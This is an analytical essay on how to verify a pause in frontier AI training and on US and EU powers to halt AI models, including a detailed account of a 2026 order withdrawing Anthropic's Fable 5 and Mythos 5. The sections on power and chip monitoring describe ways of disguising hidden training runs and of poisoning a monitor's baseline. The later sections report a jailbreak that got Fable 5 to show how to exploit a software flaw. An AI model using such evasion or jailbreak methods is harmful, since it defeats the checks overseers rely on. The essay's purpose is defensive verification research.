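A model answers a question by passing the text through its weights, a step called a forward pass. Training starts with the same step, then adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, and an update that changes the weights. The same chips can do all three, so a developer can switch a data centre from serving customers to training by changing the software.

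According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), training a model on a text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it, because training adds a backward pass that needs about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Most technical checks depend on physical differences like this.

Those differences are less useful for detecting the smaller steps. Much of reinforcement learning consists of forward passes, run while the model attempts its tasks, and generating training data with an existing model uses only forward passes. A power meter cannot show whether an answer went to a customer or into a file for the next training run.

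*How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a simple rule for a temporary pause, under which the developer uses its chips only to serve outside customers and leaves any other chips idle. It acknowledges that a developer could stockpile data beforehand, train later on records of customers' conversations, or have another company generate data and sell it back. It would therefore ban training on customer data and buying AI-generated data. An inspector could also compare the answers a data centre produces with real customers' requests and payments.

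### Asking the people who would know

The least intrusive check is reporting by insiders, which requires no equipment. A hidden training run needs engineers to start it and fix its faults, and managers to assign the chips. If 50 people know about the run and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. With only ten people, it falls to 18%. The 2% is an assumption, and the calculation treats each person's decision as independent, but colleagues who share a motive for secrecy may all stay silent.

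Rewards could make people more likely to report violations. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their accounts, or have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that the pause is holding. Scher considers such statements ineffective against a highly competent cheat, though they require few resources.

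These methods are ready to use, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined developer. They may also become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will need to know about a hidden training run. Inspectors would then have to rely more on the records that AI agents leave.

### Counting and locating the chips

To know what every chip is doing, an inspector first needs a complete list of the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends excluding chips that could not support a large training run, then checking that the rest are not being used for one. A single developer's list has to include chips it rents and chips belonging to any company it controls. An auditor can compare the list with purchase records, cloud bills and electricity bills.

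Location checks help show that chips haven't moved. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the server receives the reply within a millisecond of sending the message, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. This works only if nobody can copy the key out of the chip.

Inventories are better for detecting missing chips than for finding chips that were never listed. New AI chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make advanced ones, but governments would have to look for older chips through sales records, power use and intelligence work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes banning anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) outside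 monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Even a perfect inventory does not reveal what the chips are doing.

### Measuring power and network traffic

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with them. Power use is less regular when the chips are serving customers, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

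Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on the site's power supply could pick out this rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needed only two readings a second.

The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising the training. The most effective one hid it in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. But an inspector can combine weak evidence from many periods, and after a day the method had caught 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. The disguises that worked best also required 93–267% more computation to reach the same training result.

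All the power readings came from a simulation, and the researchers measured the overhead of the disguise on a very small model. Other work with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. An alarm should therefore lead to an inspection rather than count as proof of a breach.

Network monitoring is more intrusive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that would copy the data passing between chips and check it against the work the developer has declared. During training, large groups of chips exchange updates to the model's weights, which they don't need to do to serve customers. Engineers could add these devices to existing data centres, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware. The copied data would also include some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

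### Classifying the work on each chip

Measuring individual chips can reveal more than metering the whole building. AI chips already report their temperature, power draw, memory use and similar figures. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such figures once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, and taught a program to tell training from other work.

Two other teams clamped a sensor around a chip's power cable, which avoids relying on figures the operator could forge. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work on one Nvidia H200, then 680 more of disguised training. They found that the weight update stands out most, because its power draw differs from that of the forward and backward passes. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*,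 trained a program only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else.

| Test | Sensor | Main result | Hardest disguise | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own readings | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% caught | 3.06% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Clamp on one chip's cable | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an added rule | Part of the 3% error |
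| Kimpson | Clamp on a chip's cable | All 188 hidden episodes caught, typically in 3 seconds | At least 99.9% of periods flagged | One in 8.8 hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site meter | At least 96% caught in five minutes | 87% caught in a day | 1% per five minutes, or 0.1% per run |

These are good results for early prototypes, but even small error rates would produce many false alarms in a large data centre. If 100,000 chips were serving customers, a 3.06% false-alarm rate would flag about 3,060 of them at any moment. One alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 alarms an hour, although that rate is based on a single alarm and is therefore very uncertain. Inspectors would therefore have to look for large groups of chips that raise alarms together. This should be feasible, since Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several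 chips at once.

Kimpson also found that if the operator secretly trains while the inspector is recording examples of permitted work, the monitoring program learns to treat training as normal and can later miss it without any sign of a fault. An inspector should therefore supervise those recordings, preferably well before a pause begins.

### Recomputing part of the record

Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check in 2023, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model from DeepMind. It works in four steps:

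1. At intervals, each chip saves a short digital fingerprint of the weights it holds.
2. The developer keeps the code, data and saved weights that explain how training got from one fingerprint to the next.
3. An inspector picks some of these stretches at random and runs them again on a trusted computer.
4. If the new weights match the fingerprint, the record for that stretch is genuine.

The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the work. If 1% of the stretches are false, checking 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). In a record of 100,000 stretches, that means repeating 0.3% of the computation.

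During a pause, the developer would log customers' requests and the model's answers, and the inspector would rerun a sample of the requests on the approved model. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the inspector has to allow for small differences between the logged answers and the rerun ones.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes an alternative to rerunning the work. The company would commit to a particular model and attach to each answer a cryptographic proof that this model produced it. Anthropic suggested that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development.

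Neither method detects work that the developer leaves out of the record. Baker and colleagues would therefore add up the declared work and compare it with the total the chips could have done, estimated from sensors such as power meters. If the declared work accounts for only 90% of the total, the developer has to explain the other 10%. But chips rarely run at full efficiency, and they list how to estimate the total reliably as an unsolved problem.

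Verifying that developers only run existing models for customers also leaves no room for permitted training, such as safety experiments. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the field's effort into this approach. Verifying that training stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

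### Building the checks into the chip

The most intrusive method is to change the chips. A chip could record what it runs, sign the record with a built-in key and block unapproved software from starting. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would need similar protection before an inspector could rely on it, because a data centre's owner could otherwise send false readings or replace the monitoring program.

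Baker and colleagues expect this approach to give the clearest view of what chips are doing, but it has severe security problems. The inspector has to trust the chip's supplier, and the owner physically possesses the chip and has plenty of time to tamper with it. Developers might also have to replace many of the chips they already own.

Some parts of a system for checking that training has stopped exist, but no complete system does. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules about the work inside data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. For this estimate, they assumed that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could spread training across small sites with little loss of efficiency.

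That effort has been small so far. In August 2026, Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that only about 15 engineers worldwide were working on it full time and that total spending had been under £15 million. Anthropic took in more than that every three hours in the third quarter. Milton runs Amodo, an engineering firm that he acknowledges would benefit from more funding.

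Amodo is building a pilot that combines network monitoring with recomputation on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed such methods at the *AViD Workshop 2026*.

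### How much training a hidden share of chips allows

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s, and the developer trains on 5% of them while reporting that those chips serve customers. Assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training achieves 40% of that rate.

- Hidden chips: 100,000 × 0.05 = 5,000
- Operations per second: 5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁸
- Operations per day: 2 × 10¹⁸ × 86,400 seconds = 1.73 × 10²³
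- Days for a run of 10²⁵ operations: 10²⁵ ÷ (1.73 × 10²³) = 58

The table repeats the calculation for three sizes of training run. Scher and colleagues would ban new runs above 10²⁴ operations, the sample charter clause sets its limit at 10²⁵, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶.

| Hidden share | Hidden chips | Days for 10²⁴ | Days for 10²⁵ | Days for 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 29 | 289 | 2,894 |
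| 5% | 5,000 | 6 | 58 | 579 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 3 | 29 | 289 |
| 30% | 30,000 | 1 | 10 | 96 |

To finish a run of 10²⁶ operations within a 92-day quarter, the developer would have to hide 31% of its chips, which even fairly crude monitoring should detect. For a run of 10²⁵, it would need to hide only 3.1%, so inspectors would have to account for about 97% of the chips. For 10²⁴, they would have to account for 99.7%.

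A developer that already has a frontier model could improve it with 10²⁴ operations, which 5% of the chips would provide in under a week. That is too little computation to train a new frontier model from scratch, so checks that can rule out a large new run may still miss substantial reinforcement learning on an existing model.

Disguising the training would slow it down. If the extra computation Kimpson and colleagues measured also applied at this scale, the 58-day run would take 112 to 212 days, which is longer than the quarter.

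However, their results do not show that a meter on the main power supply would detect the run at all. They tested hidden training only down to 20% of the computing load, and here it is 5%. A separate meter for each group of 5,000 chips would solve this, because the hidden run would dominate at least one meter's reading, unless the developer spread it thinly across many groups. In that case, the network traffic between groups would be a better clue.

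A bigger fleet makes hiding easier. In a fleet of a million chips, the same 5,000 would be only 0.5%.

### When training gets cheaper

All these checks depend on dangerous training needing a lot of computation, but better algorithms achieve the same result with less. In Anthropic's illustration of an ordinary year of progress, algorithmic efficiency triples. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a third as many in a year and a ninth as many in two. With 5% of the chips hidden, the time needed would fall from 579 days to 193 after one year and 64 after two. If progress were twice as fast, it would fall to 64 days within one year.

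A fixed limit on the size of training runs therefore gets weaker over time. Inspectors could lower the limit every year, but then they would have to find smaller runs. To stop anyone from completing the equivalent of today's 10²⁵-operation run within three months, they need to account for about 97% of the chips now, 99% after one year and 99.7% after two.

Algorithmic research is difficult to stop. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But some ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers still need many chips to find out which are worth using.

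An inspector can look for the results of hidden research. If a paused developer's models keep getting better at tests, some research or training has probably continued, although scores alone don't prove it. Scher also suggests checking the code of training runs on monitored chips for new methods. A developer could still do small experiments in secret, but it would struggle to use the results in a large run without revealing them.

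Falling compute requirements for training are a manageable problem during a pause of a few months, but a pause of several years would need much more intrusive controls on research in addition to checks on chips.

### Protecting trade secrets

A developer has good reasons to limit what inspectors see. Its weights would be valuable to a thief and its training methods to a rival, and its records contain customers' private conversations.

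Power meters and chip readings avoid most of this conflict because they don't record weights, code or data. But Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical measurements of chips to recover the design and weights of models, so very detailed recordings should stay on the developer's premises. Inspectors may not need such detail, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements per second.

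Recomputation is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because the inspector's computer has to run the developer's model. One solution is confidential computing, in which a chip processes protected data and releases only an agreed result. Both sides can read the checking program in advance, so the developer knows it will report, for example, only whether two fingerprints match, and the inspector knows the program really ran.

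In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, in which each side ran agreed code on private data without revealing the data to the others. This method also protects the inspector, who may not want the developer to see the tests. Harack thinks existing chips are probably secure enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them against a serious attack by a country like the United States or China. For such cases, he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides guard.

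If only the inspector sees the confidential evidence, the public has to trust the inspector. The inspector should therefore at least publish how many chips it checked, how many alarms it received and how it resolved them.

### What one company could do now

Governments checking each other have to worry about secret data centres and tampered chips. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a summary by a non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting data centres down, because the technical tools aren't ready. AI Futures Project also thinks unprepared countries might have to switch off most of their chips.

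A single company is easier to check. It has invoices, cloud contracts and thousands of employees who can leave, and it would find it much harder than a government to run a secret data centre. AI Futures Project considers auditors with extensive internal access sufficient for domestic rules. A developer that already has embedded evaluators could add the following without waiting for a treaty:

1. Give the evaluators a full list of its chips, including rented ones, and let a financial auditor check it against bills. Cloud providers would confirm what they rent to the developer.
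2. Let the evaluators read the software logs that show which job each chip is running, and keep copies that the developer cannot alter.
3. Install meters that the evaluators own on each large group of chips, and record examples of permitted work under their supervision before any pause.
4. Switch off chips that have no permitted work. An inspector can confirm this with a simple power reading, without any classifier.
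5. Ban the use of customer data and purchased AI-generated data for training during a pause, and keep records of any data the company generates itself.
6. Promise whistleblowers a share of any money the company forfeits. Ten per cent of one week's payment from the hypothetical $6.8 billion stake would be about $52 million, payable only if the arbitrators find a breach.
7. Hold an unannounced drill in which the evaluators start a small training run and see whether the monitoring catches it.

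The first, second, fourth and fifth measures need little new technology. The meters are more experimental, and the drill would provide some of the missing evidence about how they perform in a real data centre.

Together, the measures could allow a much smaller stake. Suppose the meters have an 87% chance of catching a hidden run and the staff independently have a 64% chance. The chance that the run escapes both would be 0.13 × 0.36, or about 5%, so the chance of detection would be 95%. If escrow also made punishment 95% likely, the break-even stake would fall from $6.8 billion to about $3.8 billion. The 87% comes from a simulation and the 64% from an assumption about staff, so a developer should not reduce its stake until real tests support both figures.

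## Government powers to order a halt

A developer willing to lose its stake and defy its evaluators can keep training. A government can stop it with a halt order, which legally requires a developer to stop training, offering or releasing a model. Disobeying can be a crime, so executives who would be willing to spend shareholders' money on a fine might have to risk prison.

The one clear US example is a June 2026 Commerce Department order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks. The order affected who could use those models but left Anthropic free to train others. It therefore shows how fast a government can act, but not whether it could stop a training run.

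### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was available to the general public and had safeguards to block hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

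Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

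At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic did not do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

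### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then acted "reluctantly" (reproduced in Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He argued that a jailbreak that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition.

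Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic later tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

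The published evidence favours Anthropic on the jailbreak, though most of it comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at the company's request, also thought the response was "way out of line" with the findings. The government has not published its own evidence.

The two sides also disagree about the warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says it had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection, and that the officials who called on Friday would not explain the threat.

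The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The press reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says nobody raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection, but the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order.

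A developer that doesn't know what a halt order is based on can't tell how to satisfy it.

### Whether remote use is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Export Administration Regulations allow the Commerce Department to send such a letter privately, telling a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without a public rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one this broad.

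Lutnick cited a regulation on exports that support military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the regulation an odd choice, because the order covered people from every foreign country and did not identify any military-intelligence use.

A rule on "deemed exports" explains how the order could reach people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers disagree about what Anthropic releases when a foreigner types a question and gets an answer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguished three possibilities:

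- *The weights.* These are the clearest example of controlled technology, but customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
- *Dangerous answers.* The regulations cover information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole.
- *Any use of the model.* The order depended on this reading, which has the least support. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

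Commerce's best argument is probably that selling access to a model gives away part of the technology, because a rival can collect huge numbers of the model's answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software, where the regulations exempt the machine-readable form of a program from the deemed-export rule even though people can reverse-engineer it.

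Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) found the government's case persuasive, arguing that when a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies that they might need controls on any internal tool that sends foreign employees' requests to a restricted model.

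The argument that ordinary use is not an export looks stronger, but it didn't help Anthropic in June. A company facing criminal penalties will usually obey an order before contesting it, and Anthropic complied in under five hours. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts these decisions from most of the usual court review of agency decisions, so a developer would have to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

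MLex (2026) reported on 24 June that Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its product on Fable 5, had sued to block the order. Commerce withdrew the order six days later, and no court is known to have decided whether remote use is an export.

### How access returned

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the evidence and asked whether other models had the same capability, what would end the order and who would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had skipped a notice process required by the statute on emerging technology.

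Access came back in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

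By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It had also agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic added promises of its own, including early access for government testers and computing power for their research.

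Of the agreed terms, only the filter addressed the jailbreak. The others may be good policy, but the government negotiated them while Anthropic's best product was off the market. Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) pointed out that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the listing.

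### Other American powers

On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system in which developers may submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' hacking ability, and the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

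Trump had cancelled a stricter version of the executive order, saying it could hurt American competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reported that Sacks helped secure a passage stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That passage limits only what officials can do under that section, so the Commerce Department kept its powers under export law and Lutnick could impose a licence requirement days later.

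In practice the system became less voluntary. A developer that has seen a rival lose its best model overnight is unlikely to refuse a government request. On the day that Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It did so although it had complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

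The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of other work and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. Officials could in theory use it to direct chips away from a training run. The nearest precedent is from April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act to keep masks and gloves in the country. But Congress designed the Act to get things made, and a president would have to explain why national defence needed those chips elsewhere. The Act is better suited to gathering information. In 2023 President Biden used it to require developers to report large training runs and safety test results, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

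*Emergency economic powers* let the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and then block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury has used them to deny some cloud services to Russia. According to the Harvard essay, they would be an even weaker legal basis than export law for an order like Lutnick's, because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials". They also fit poorly if an American company trains a dangerous model on American chips, since the threat would come from inside the country.

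The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label only stops the military and contractors working for it from using a company's models. None of these powers clearly allows the US government to stop a domestic training run because the model is dangerous.

### The European Commission's power

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also require safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.

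The Commission would normally reach that point in stages. Its AI Office can demand documents and then evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert. The AI Office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requires anything. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses to comply. The developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

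The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 returned. It is not known to have restricted or recalled any model. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about hacking by AI agents, which is a much earlier step than a restriction or recall.

The power to restrict or recall a model applies to the European market. A developer could withdraw its model there, sell it everywhere else and keep training the next one. In June, Europeans lost access to Fable 5 because of an American order, which showed how much depends on the US government.

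If a developer offers during the structured dialogue to take certain measures, the Commission can make that offer binding. A developer could therefore propose a pause on releases in Europe, with its own trigger and resumption condition, and once these were binding it would need the Commission's agreement to change them. But it could do this only after the Commission had opened a case.

### The bills before Congress

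Four federal proposals would create clearer powers, but none was law in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the first three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who can act | What they can stop | On what finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary | Development, release or internal use | An imminent catastrophic risk |
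| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Release of an advanced model | None; the developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Commerce Secretary | Release, plus emergency halts | Unacceptable danger |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, in the statute itself | Superintelligence, its listed precursors and, for a time, advanced development | The system has a prohibited trait |

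**The FRONTIER Act** has the most detailed procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support, so the details may change further. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes how an order would have worked under the July version:

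1. A licensed outside evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that. The order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
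4. Each order must state its basis and what would end it. Once the developer meets those conditions or the risk has passed, the Secretary must lift the order.
5. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington and appeal from there.

Almost every step addresses something that went wrong in June. Lutnick would have had to write down the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would have received a copy.

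The standard is also much higher. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Amazon's jailbreak, as Anthropic describes it, would have fallen far short of that threshold. But Anthropic could not have relied entirely on its argument that rival models found the same flaws, because the bill excludes information that people can easily get elsewhere only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar exclusion.

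Violating an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer in the running example gains about $37 million a day by ignoring a pause, so if each day counts as one violation, the fine would take back at most 27% of the gain. The main deterrent is that a wilful violation would be a crime.

The July bill would also have made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would have prevented them from improvising orders for that reason, although an administration could still have said it was acting on other grounds, such as espionage.

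**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which has to wait if it can't show its model is safe. But the requirement applies to release, so a company could keep training while it waits for approval.

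**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, could use them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast developers' models gain capabilities, or the resources used to build them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. Of the three Commerce Department proposals, SAFE comes closest to regulating the pace of development directly. The Secretary of Commerce would get emergency halting powers almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

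Under MONITOR and SAFE, a developer could challenge a refusal or a halt in federal court, like any other agency decision, unless the final text provides a different route.

**The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover systems people already use. No official would need to find that a particular model was dangerous, which leaves much less room for favouritism. But officials also could not correct a mistake, because only Congress could relax the ban. A developer's main defence would be that its system lacks the prohibited traits.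 In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

All the testing regimes need staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing another proposal, says a mandatory assessment is effective only if the agency can keep up with every release. It adds that with about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This argument favours SAFE's approach over those of MONITOR and FRONTIER, which rely on outside organisations.

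### Political abuse and the need for speed

Officials could use a halt power to punish companies they dislike, and the June order does little to ease that fear. The government singled out a company it was already fighting, acted on evidence it did not share, and did not restrict similar abilities in other models. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That may have been true of the models' full abilities, but Anthropic says the jailbreak did not expose those.

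Even a well-meaning official had no published standard to apply. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identified two standards the government might have been using. The first would allow it to restrict a model only if the model lets an adversary do something new. The second would allow it to restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if other available models have the same capability. Anthropic's evidence about other models is close to decisive under the first standard but irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thought agencies would gradually adopt the second because it is easier to administer, and it would cover nearly every frontier model.

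Governments still have a serious reason to act before the facts are clear, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, thezvi defended Anthropic's position but warned against assuming that the company will be right next time. The evidence against the next model might be just as incomplete at first.

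A short initial order reconciles much of this. If a needless halt costs $37 million a day and a justified one prevents an expected $10 billion of harm, the earlier formula, C ÷ (C + H), gives a required probability of danger that depends on how long the halt lasts:

| Length of halt | Cost if needless | Probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $259 million | 2.5% |
| 45 days | $1.7 billion | 14% |
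| 92 days | $3.4 billion | 25% |

An official could reasonably order a week's halt on thin evidence but should need much more evidence to extend it. A week prevents the harm only if it is long enough to fix the problem or to justify a longer order. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this approach, but its 45 days is a long time to keep a company's best product off the market on a preliminary finding. The government could disclose its technical evidence to the developer within 48 hours, in a secure room if necessary, and an independent panel could review it within a week.

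Shortly before he received Lutnick's letter, Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous models and asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic repeated on 12 June that it supported such a power as part of a fair process set out in law.

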